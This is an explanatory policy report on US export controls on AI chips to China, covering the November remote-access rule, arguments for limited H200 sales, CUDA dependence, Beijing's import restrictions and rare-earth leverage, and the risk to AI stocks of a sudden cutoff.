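Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, doubted that Beijing would retaliate so drastically while its economy was weak. He thought some officials might welcome the end of rentals, because Chinese technology companies would then have to invest in domestic suppliers. That weakens Patel's point about retaliation but supports his point about Chinese chipmakers. Both men want controls on chipmaking machines to deal with that problem.

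The off switch also works much better against running a model than against training one. If Tencent runs a chatbot on rented chips, ending the contract shuts the chatbot down, at least until Tencent finds other chips. But if Tencent has used those chips to train a model, it can copy the finished model to China, and ending the contract won't get it back. Amodei's worst case is a model trained in secret and handed to the Chinese military, and an off switch would do little to prevent that unless someone used it before the training was complete.

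RASA may be closer to what Patel wants than he suggests. In a note in the podcast's transcript, Quinn Ennis says the bill is designed to cover only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and would not restrict rentals for running those models. The bill also bans nothing by itself. The Commerce Department could use it to license rentals from American cloud companies and refuse the rest, which is roughly Patel's plan.

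The two sides disagree most clearly about data centres in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover. McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless BIS closes it. By Patel's reasoning, Virginia is a good place for it, because Washington could cut off access there more easily than almost anywhere else. The AI Overwatch Act's language on remote access, as Eastland describes it, is aimed at data centres overseas, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent computing in Virginia.

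## The case for continuing limited sales

Dylan Patel would keep Chinese companies dependent on American compute by renting it to them, while the Trump administration tried to do so by selling them chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said he wanted to withhold the best and latest chips but sell the H20, which he called a "deprecated chip", to take customers from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Five months later, Trump extended the policy to the much faster H200.

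Supporters of limited sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy decent Nvidia chips will keep writing their software for them. They also argue that Chinese purchases help pay for the next generation of chips, which Americans get first, and that having to compete for customers at home makes Huawei a weaker competitor abroad. Someone who accepts these arguments can still support strict controls on chipmaking machines, since the machines would let China make replacements for the chips it buys. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June that the controls on machines were crucial to keeping America's lead, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

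### What Huang and the administration say

Jensen Huang argued for continuing limited sales in a five-page statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, eight days after Nvidia reinstated him. He wrote that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He conceded that his view "does not mean every sale should be permitted", as quoted in Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026). He said America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win" within the boundaries set by national security.

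Huang had been less accommodating in April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him repeatedly whether more powerful chips could help China carry out cyberattacks. Kantrowitz (2026) writes in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* that Huang evaded the question and instead asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". The December statement brings Huang closer to Sacks, who always wanted to hold back the newest chips.

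The administration gave only brief official reasons for allowing H200 sales. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In the rule, BIS called the change necessary for the security benefits of American leadership in AI, but the background section doesn't explain how selling chips to China would help. Sacks did offer an explanation, arguing that American competition would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch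 up.

Kessler defended the policy differently in July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He also said that BIS had screened the buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale. That may have reassured members worried about China's army, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument in January. If selling H200s strengthens the American ecosystem by keeping Chinese developers in it, so few sales can't have strengthened it much.

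The safeguards also depend on accurate information. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, warned in January that the rule would rely on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their customers, according to The Telegraph India's *US lawmakers question Trump’s decision to allow Nvidia to sell AI chips*. One approved buyer, Alibaba, has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since June.

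Nvidia has a large financial interest in these sales. In 2025, Huang complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He lobbied Trump in person that July, and The New York Times reported that Nvidia announced the H20's return within days of their Oval Office meeting. Elizabeth Warren told the Senate hearing on 3 December that Trump apparently still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. Nvidia would presumably make the same case whether or not it was sound, so each step of the argument needs checking.

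### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is the software platform that Nvidia has built around its chips since 2006. It lets programmers write code for these chips in a version of C++, which a compiler turns into instructions the chips can carry out. It also includes libraries of ready-made routines for the operations AI models use most, such as multiplying large grids of numbers and passing results between chips. CUDA is free, but Nvidia supports it only on its own chips.

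Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They use a toolkit such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines in the background. PyTorch can also run on Huawei's Ascend chips through Huawei's platform, CANN. A trained model is a file of numbers that anyone can copy to a different machine. For a simple model, moving to another chip may require changing only a few lines of code.

Large models are harder to move to a different chip because developers have added so much of their own code to make them fast. Engineers write custom routines, called kernels, for the memory and arithmetic units of a particular chip, and would have to rewrite them for a new one. They would also have to rework how they divide the model among thousands of chips, since the links between the chips differ. Then they would need to check that small differences in rounding don't ruin a training run that lasts for weeks.

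Until that work is finished, the new chips run well below their potential. Suppose a developer gets 40% of the theoretical speed out of 10,000 Nvidia chips, but only 25% out of Huawei chips with the same theoretical speed. It would need 16,000 Huawei chips to do the same work, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. Moving a finished model is usually easier than moving the training of a new one, because the developer has fewer kernels to rewrite and no long training run that errors could ruin. So leaving CUDA is probably harder for companies that train models than for those that only run them.

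Older chips could maintain this dependence because the H200 and Blackwell both use Nvidia's CUDA platform. Most code written for one works on the other, although engineers must rewrite the most finely tuned parts to get full speed. A Chinese company that spends three years working on H200s will have more CUDA code and more engineers who know CUDA, which gives other developers a reason to write for Nvidia chips too. In a podcast quoted in Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang*, Huang called the number of chips already in use "the single most important part of an architecture" because developers want their software to reach many people.

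But the older chip has to be clearly better than what Huawei sells, or few customers will buy it. If Huawei catches up with the H200, Washington will have to allow sales of a faster chip or give up the strategy. Anyone who supports limited sales for this reason should therefore expect the limit to rise over time.

The best-known counterexamples are American. Kantrowitz points out that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models were built outside Nvidia's ecosystem, and that of the three leading AI developers only OpenAI relies on Nvidia. Huang replies that Anthropic is "a unique instance, not a trend". TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* summarises his explanation that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early and tied it to their chips, and that Anthropic had already done a great deal of work on the alternatives by the time Nvidia was ready to invest.

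That story suggests that a capable company with a chipmaker's backing can manage without CUDA. Alibaba and ByteDance have good engineers, and Beijing is pushing them towards Chinese chips. It also suggests that developers who have done the work of switching tend to stay on the new platform. This may be the best argument against even a temporary halt in licensed sales. If a halt lasts long enough for Chinese developers to rebuild their software for Ascend, resuming sales won't necessarily bring them back.

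However, the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers already own, rent abroad or buy from smugglers also keep them on CUDA. While those routes stay open, a few more licensed H200s add little to their dependence on it. They would add more if Washington closed the other routes, as it began trying to do in November.

### Money for research and Huawei's home market

Nvidia spends billions of dollars designing each new generation of chips, and that cost is about the same however many it sells. Extra sales in China therefore help pay for chips that American customers get first. The US government also gets a share. A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter would come to $600 million.

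The claim that sales to China fund research is the weakest step in the case. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it probably has enough money for research without them. While chips are scarce, sales to China may also just replace sales to Americans. The January rule forbids this, but the more strictly BIS enforces that condition, the fewer chips Nvidia can sell to China and the less revenue the policy brings in. The money may matter more to AMD, a much smaller rival that also sells to China.

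The argument about Huawei is stronger. A chipmaker that has a large market to itself can spread its design costs over more chips. Its customers also find faults in its software and write kernels for its chips, which makes the chips easier to sell to others. If Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it could use these advantages to offer Ascend systems to governments and companies in other countries. Huang told investors in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad".

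Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is especially worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. If those companies build their models on Nvidia chips, the models run well on American hardware from the first day. If they build them on Ascend chips, a data centre in Indonesia that wants to use the models has a reason to buy Ascend as well. In April, Huang said it would be "extremely foolish" to end up with open models that run only on foreign technology and closed ones that run on American technology, according to Recently Heard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly Lost His Composure’ When Pressed*.

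Kantrowitz thinks Huang could have made an even better argument, that exporting Nvidia's technology makes AI models more likely to carry American values. He suspects that Huang can't say so openly for fear of China's reaction. But it is hard to see how exporting chips would have this effect. A model's behaviour comes from its data and its developers' choices, and DeepSeek can train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square just as well on an Nvidia H200 as on a Huawei Ascend.

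Whether American sales would hold Huawei back depends on what limits it. If Huawei can already sell every chip its suppliers make, competition from Nvidia won't reduce its sales now. It might still reduce private investment in new factories, or the effort that Alibaba puts into Huawei's software. Beijing can replace lost investment with subsidies, but it would have more trouble making up for engineers who would rather use something else.

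### Whether Beijing would stay dependent

Matt Pottinger, a senior White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told Congress in January that it was a "fantasy" to think American sales would discourage Chinese chipmakers. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, argues that Beijing treats the purchases as a way to relieve the shortage at China's leading AI companies while its chipmakers catch up, and can end them when it no longer needs them. On this view, America would be helping China replace American chips by selling it the compute it needs most.

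Sacks came close to agreeing days after Trump allowed H200 exports. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in an interview reported in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, attributing this to a desire for "semiconductor independence". A month later, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country.

Huang called the assumption that Nvidia would lose China anyway a "loser premise". He rejects the comparison with electric cars and phones, where Chinese companies learned to compete with Tesla and Apple. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a driver can change brands overnight, but computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main designs for ordinary processors, have lasted because they are so slow and difficult to replace.

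This argument is persuasive about companies that are free to choose. ByteDance would probably keep buying Nvidia chips for years if left alone. But Beijing can order it to switch, and has already shown it is willing to make its companies go without H200s. Huang has also argued that China could build leading models without Nvidia by linking large numbers of weaker Huawei chips. The two claims are compatible, since a company may be able to leave CUDA and still prefer not to. Together, they imply that leaving CUDA is expensive but possible, and a government may be willing to pay for the switch.

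A better reply is that limited sales could slow Huawei's progress. Chinese regulators held back most of the H200s they could have let in, which suggests that they expected the imports to hurt Huawei as well as help China. Slowing Huawei by even a few years could benefit the United States if those are the years in which AI matters most.

Extra compute would be most useful to China during those same few years, which weakens that reply. Beijing also controls how many chips come in. The case-by-case import licences it began granting in August fit FDD's account fairly well, because they let regulators admit enough H200s to help ByteDance and Tencent without taking many customers from Huawei. Sales on those terms would give China some of the benefit while creating little dependence on American chips. The case for limited sales would be much stronger if Beijing let its companies buy freely, but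 it has given no sign that it will.

### Sacks's verdict in December

Sacks spent much of 2026 defending the president's freedom to sell. In January, he opposed the AI Overwatch Act, endorsing a post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sacks has since stepped down as AI czar and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In November, he accused the AI safety groups that had welcomed Huang's resignation of wanting the government to control "all the models and all the chips". He made the remark on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026).

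By early December, he thought he had lost. He said on another episode of *All-In* that the policy of selling deprecated chips to China was politically dead after Huang's long questioning in Congress, according to the summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Credit Spreads, China Chip Policy, and Buffett's Legacy* (2026). Trump also seemed less inclined to fight for it. On 4 December, he said he had told Republicans, "you have to do what you want to do", in remarks broadcast in NPR's *Looking back at a rocky week for NVIDIA* (2026). Democrats, who have criticised the H200 sales more openly than Republicans, take control of Congress in January.

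Sacks was making a political forecast. The law still allows H200 sales, and the defence bill before Congress apparently wouldn't stop them. But the policy would revive only if Trump defended new licences before a hostile Congress, Nvidia resumed shipping, and Beijing let the chips in.

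## Beijing's case against the controls and its means of retaliation

Chinese officials condemn Washington for restricting AI chips, yet they have kept most of the H200s that Washington approved out of the mainland. Both actions make sense if Beijing wants to decide for itself when Chinese companies start and stop using American chips.

Beijing can also retaliate by restricting exports of critical materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, and in 2025 it showed that withholding such materials can stop factories abroad. Such retaliation could cause an economic shock even if losing the Chinese market did American chipmakers little harm.

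### The ministries' complaints

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for a country applying its laws beyond its borders. He said Washington was using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese industry, interfering in China's trade with other countries and disrupting supply chains, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said much the same that day and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

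The complaint about other countries has some merit, because the November rule and Nvidia's pause on orders in Southeast Asia both affect Malaysian companies that have no Chinese customers. Beijing had objected to an even broader application of US controls in May 2025, when BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering in how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

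Beijing objects to the reach of American export controls, which it calls long-arm jurisdiction, but it has written similar rules. In October 2025, it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) compares these rules to the American ones.

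Both ministries also say the November rule breaks an understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Washington says the rule closes loopholes in old restrictions, and complains that Chinese magnets are arriving more slowly than expected. Because the bargain is unwritten, it is hard to say which side broke it first.

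### Why Beijing restricts American chips at home

Beijing is limiting purchases of Nvidia's chips mainly because it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Washington's policy changes on the H20 in 2025 showed that risk. Chinese chipmakers also need customers. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry in December 2025. That same month, *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (Geo News, 2025) reported that companies wanting H200s would have to explain why Chinese suppliers couldn't meet their needs.

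Chinese regulators also cite security. In July 2025, they summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track H20 chips or turn them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. The concern is plausible because the Chip Security Act could require location tracking of exported chips, though it also suits a government that wants companies to buy from Huawei.

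Beijing has tried to compromise by treating training models differently from running them. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might be allowed to buy some H200s for training, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says the total could be under 200,000 chips. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

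One large order doesn't fully fit this division. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. China's industry ministry had told some companies that it intended to approve such purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Perhaps Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips even for running models, or perhaps Beijing worries less about depending on a weaker product.

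### What Chinese technology companies want

Chinese technology companies want more compute than this policy allows, and Beijing has helped to create a shortage that raises the prices they pay. In late October, a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for more than six million yuan, or about $900,000. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources, although hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

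Renting computing power abroad had eased this conflict, because a Chinese company could train its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while Beijing reserved the domestic market for Huawei. The November rule threatens that arrangement.

Tencent's Martin Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" because everyone would have less advanced compute, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected the rule to slow Tencent's next model. But Tencent didn't expect much damage to its cloud revenue, because its cloud business mostly runs finished models and can do so on Chinese chips. Lau also thought the restrictions would speed up the development of those chips, The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* reported.

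Chinese chipmakers stand to gain from the same rule. On 17 November, shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Beijing therefore hears from companies on both sides. Executives can criticise Washington more safely than their own government's import policy, so their public comments may understate how much they dislike that policy.

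### The materials China could withhold

An AI chip is mostly silicon, which China doesn't control. The materials China could withhold matter more for the equipment around the chip and for the machines that make it.

Gallium compounds go into lasers that carry data between servers and into some of the chips that manage servers' power. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey fact sheet (Schnebele, 2026). American users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of that year, enough for about nine weeks at their rate of 19,000 kilograms a year. The survey has no figure for any government stockpile.

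Germanium's largest American use is in optical fibre, which links data centres and the servers inside them. Some chip production also uses germane, a gas made from germanium. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, names China as the leading producer without giving its share, which other estimates put at about 60%. Nobody publishes total American stocks. The US government planned to sell up to 5,000 kilograms from its stockpile in the 2025 fiscal year, which would cover about two months of use at the 2021 rate.

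The rare earths are 17 metals. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of machines that etch chips with plasma. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium help magnets stay strong when hot, and such magnets go into precision motors, including some in chipmaking machines. China does nearly 70% of the world's rare-earth mining and about 90% of the processing, according to The Independent's *China's rare earth export delay offers US a chance*. Processing matters more because a mine in California is of limited use if its ore has to be refined in China.

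USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) lists no US government stockpile of heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium. Companies keep their own stocks but rarely disclose them. The effects of China's past export slowdown are the best guide to how long these stocks would last.

### How China tightened licensing in 2025

In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced global tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exports were still allowed, but Nation Thailand's *China escalates rare earth controls to include mining technologies* (2025) describes approval bottlenecks that affected supply chains worldwide. In May, less than two months after the licensing rules began, Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

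China went much further on 9 October. It added five more rare earths to its export controls, restricted the technology for processing them and announced the 0.1% rule. It also said it would review exports for advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, case by case. That could have given Beijing a say over supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Ministry presented the measures partly as a response to a US rule of 29 September that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

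Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the October measures for a year, and Trump dropped the tariff threat. Washington also suspended its rule on subsidiaries, so China had used minerals to win at least a temporary retreat on export controls.

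In November 2025, China separately suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The April licensing system stayed in place, as did a ban on supplying the US military.

Shortages continued during the truce. In February 2026, two suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were turning some customers away, according to Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026). Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes part of the later shortfall to tighter Chinese restrictions on Japan. A truce that suspends the newest rules can therefore leave China considerable scope to restrict supply by processing licences slowly.

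### The truce and China's response since 16 November

The truce expires on 10 January 2027. China has extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth measures to the same day, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stressed that the extension did not end China's export controls.

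That extension showed restraint, since Beijing could have retaliated against the chip rule by letting the suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November. Zhou Mi, a Commerce Ministry researcher, said China was being patient while Washington "tries to decide what they want to do". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further. Both spoke to Bloomberg for an article that The Straits Times published as *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

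By early December, China had announced one notable new export control. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain advanced legged robots and related technology. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats this as a response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots, so the control is weak evidence of retaliation for the chip rule. The control may also hurt Chinese companies. Unitree, a leading robot maker, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*.

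Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. On 25 November, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and has warned that it could double the rate. The defence bill could also trigger Chinese retaliation, because the MATCH Act would press Dutch and Japanese companies to join restrictions on China's chip factories.

### Whether retaliation could do more damage than lost chip sales

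The United States imported only about $200 million of gallium metal, gallium arsenide wafers and germanium in 2025, less than a tenth of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. But the damage from losing a material can be much greater than the amount spent on it. For example, a chip factory that can't replace worn yttrium-coated parts may have to cut production for every customer.

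The ban on gallium was much less effective than China's market share would suggest. It was in force for most of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that American gallium imports more than doubled and their average price rose about 30%. Companies rerouted some shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Some buyers were probably also stockpiling, although the metal doesn't appear in the survey's count of users' stocks.

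Germanium was harder to replace. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and its average price in Europe doubled. Tolcin reports that China's germanium exports to all countries fell to 7,520 kilograms in the first nine months of 2025, from 36,656 kilograms in the same months of 2023.

Another ban aimed only at the United States would therefore probably do less damage than the loss of Nvidia's Chinese sales. A worldwide freeze on heavy rare earths and yttrium lasting several months could do far more, since it would affect carmakers and aircraft companies as well as Nvidia's suppliers. But it would also hurt Japan, South Korea and Europe. Beijing needs some of those governments to resist American pressure over chipmaking machines, and they would have less reason to do so if the freeze were shutting their factories.

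China would lose money too. Its factories make circuit boards, optical modules and power equipment for data centres abroad, so its exports would fall if a shock stopped American companies building data centres. Washington could also add tariffs on China's other exports. Xi has a political reason to avoid a crisis as well, Dan Wang of Eurasia Group told AFP, because the Communist Party holds its congress in October 2027 (The Standard, *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, 2026).

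Each threat also encourages buyers to find other suppliers. Companies have announced new gallium projects in countries including Australia, Canada and South Korea. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) argues that businesses will often keep alternative suppliers even after China relaxes its restrictions. But building refineries takes years. David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told S&P Global that he expected bottlenecks in heavy rare earths outside China throughout 2026 and 2027. China could still do serious damage for at least the next year if it were willing to accept the consequences.

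## The argument that a cutoff would crash AI stocks

China wouldn't have to retaliate for a cutoff to hurt the United States. Some investors and commentators think that losing Chinese demand would be enough to bring down AI shares, and the wider economy with them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Chinese companies account for more of chipmakers' sales than the chipmakers disclose, because they also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones.
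2. A halt removes that demand faster than other buyers can take up the chips.
3. Analysts cut their forecasts of chipmakers' earnings.
4. Investors also pay a lower earnings multiple (the share price divided by yearly earnings per share), because they had been paying for fast growth.
5. Nvidia can no longer afford to invest in its customers or guarantee their debts. Some neoclouds, the often heavily indebted companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, go bankrupt.
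6. Companies build fewer data centres, households that own shares spend less, and a recession follows.

### Who makes the argument

Technology investors Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya host the *All-In* podcast with David Sacks. Calacanis has warned of a chip ban and a recession. Palihapitiya has estimated the damage at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of economic growth.

On the television channel MS NOW on 23 November, Calacanis argued that Chinese dominance in AI would threaten humanity, and that Nvidia's success "is about the history of the species, not these nation-states", as Houck (2026) reports in *Diversity of Thought?* He sees a strong Nvidia as part of the defence against China, so in his view a ban that damaged the company would also harm security.

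Palihapitiya worried about AI debt before the November controls. "The entire United States economy is levered to the AI complex," he said in an episode covered by Asianet Newsable's *Chamath Palihapitiya Sounds The Alarm On AI's $400 Billion Debt Problem*. He considers companies that rent out compute the most exposed, because their income is short-term and speculative while their debts are long-term and fixed. He compares them to airlines, which need full planes to cover their costs. But the German article *Chamath Palihapitiya warnt Aktionäre* reports that he expects the largest cloud companies to survive a dip.

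His estimate is about the right size for a general collapse in data-centre building. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reckons that such a collapse could reduce investment by roughly 0.85% of GDP a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Shares 'Three Great Charts'*. But Slok was describing a case where demand for AI disappointed everywhere. A China cutoff would do as much damage only if it also set off a collapse among American customers.

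Palihapitiya would presumably lose money if companies stopped building data centres. His AI software company, 8090, is also developing land with about six gigawatts of power connections, and his investment firm was an early backer of the AI chip designer Groq. But he has been telling investors to reduce risk, which someone trying to prop up the boom would be unlikely to do.

Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, a late-November column by a Bloomberg Opinion writer who covers Asian markets, lays out more of this argument. Semiconductor companies make up 13% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but analysts expect them to deliver more than half of its earnings growth next year. The column warns of a "double blow" if profits return to normal, because both earnings forecasts and valuation multiples would fall.

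If a cutoff reduces both a company's earnings and the multiple of earnings that investors will pay, the two declines compound. Suppose a company earns $10 a share and investors pay 30 times earnings, so a share costs $300. If earnings fall 15%, to $8.50, and investors now pay only 24 times earnings, the share price drops 32%, to $204.

The column cites a Goldman Sachs warning that the whole index could fall to about 5,600 if earnings forecasts returned to their 30-year trend and its valuation multiple to the long-term average of 17. That would be a 23% drop from the close of about 7,292 that 24/7 Wall St. reported for 4 December. But Goldman's scenario covers a return to normal profits and valuations for any reason, and the column doesn't show that losing Chinese customers would cause one.

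The column also expects the damage to spread to makers of power equipment, such as Caterpillar and GE Vernova, and to companies that depend on consumers feeling rich. Platypus Economics' *The Most Expensive Shag in History?* estimates that the fall in Nvidia's shares in the week Jensen Huang resigned cost American households about $500 billion, and calls this an "anti-stimulus". That term overstates the effect on spending, because the richest 1% of Americans hold about half of all stocks and are less likely than most people to cut back on everyday purchases such as groceries.

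### How much of the demand is hidden

Ending licensed sales alone probably can't set off a crash in AI stocks, because Nvidia's revenue forecast already excludes those sales. The argument therefore depends on the cutoff also stopping remote access and chip diversion.

Those two routes are also the hardest to see in company accounts, because the revenue depends on Chinese customers but doesn't appear as Chinese. Nvidia's sale appears as Malaysian if a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips and rents them all to ByteDance, and as Singaporean if a smuggler buys them through a front company in Singapore.

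Customs records offer some evidence of diversion. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade they can see at $11 billion or more in 2026, not counting any chips that Chinese companies rent.

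SemiAnalysis sells detailed estimates of chip shipments, so it benefits from interest in the subject. The price evidence is still hard to explain without a substantial trade in AI servers.

In a column, Mint suggests a much larger figure. Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's sales until the company stopped reporting revenue by billing address in October 2025, and Mint considers what would happen if much of the $104 billion billed there was Chinese demand. That assumption is doubtful, because a billing address only shows where Nvidia sent the invoice. A company can pay from Singapore for chips it installs in Texas.

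Some hidden Chinese demand would also survive the November rule. If Chinese companies move their renting to the United States, as Chris McGuire expects, Nvidia will replace a lost customer in Malaysia with one in Virginia. If Washington also blocked renting in the United States, Chinese companies would have fewer places to rent and the shock to Nvidia would be larger.

### Why a sudden halt does more damage

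A sudden halt leaves companies with inventory and manufacturing capacity they bought to serve Chinese customers. Chipmakers order capacity months ahead and can't cancel it all in a week. Few other customers want chips designed for China, like the H20. A standard Blackwell server is easier to resell, but the next buyer may not have a building or a power connection ready.

Some of this began to happen in Southeast Asia in November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told customers there they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

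To see why an operator might sell, suppose it rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each. It takes in $14.6 million a month and owes $11 million, mostly in loan repayments. When the tenant has to leave, the operator loses that income but still has to repay its loans. It can break even if it finds new tenants at about $1.51 an hour, but it may run out of cash first.

If many operators lose Chinese customers at once, they compete for the same tenants and push rents down for everyone, including neoclouds that never had a Chinese customer. If they sell their chips instead, the price of used chips falls. Lenders often hold chips as security for their loans, so they may demand more money from borrowers or refuse to lend. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money can face similar demands and have to sell when prices are already falling.

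Cheaper compute helps the companies that rent it. An American start-up that couldn't afford 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each might rent them at $1.40. That limits the damage to the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help the operator that needs to charge $1.51 an hour.

### What a phased restriction would change

Washington could instead reduce Chinese access over a year or two. It might ban new rental contracts immediately but let existing ones run out, or start the limit on Chinese use above 12 million TPP and lower it in stages. Operators would have time to replace their tenants, and chipmakers could adjust their orders. The November rule's 90-day window gives them a little time, but three months is not long to find new tenants for a large building.

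The Remote Access Security Act would allow a more gradual approach. The Commerce Department would consult chipmakers, AI developers and cloud companies before deciding how large a cluster must be for the restrictions to apply, according to a note in ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* Operators would at least learn from the consultation that they should avoid commitments such as a five-year lease with Alibaba.

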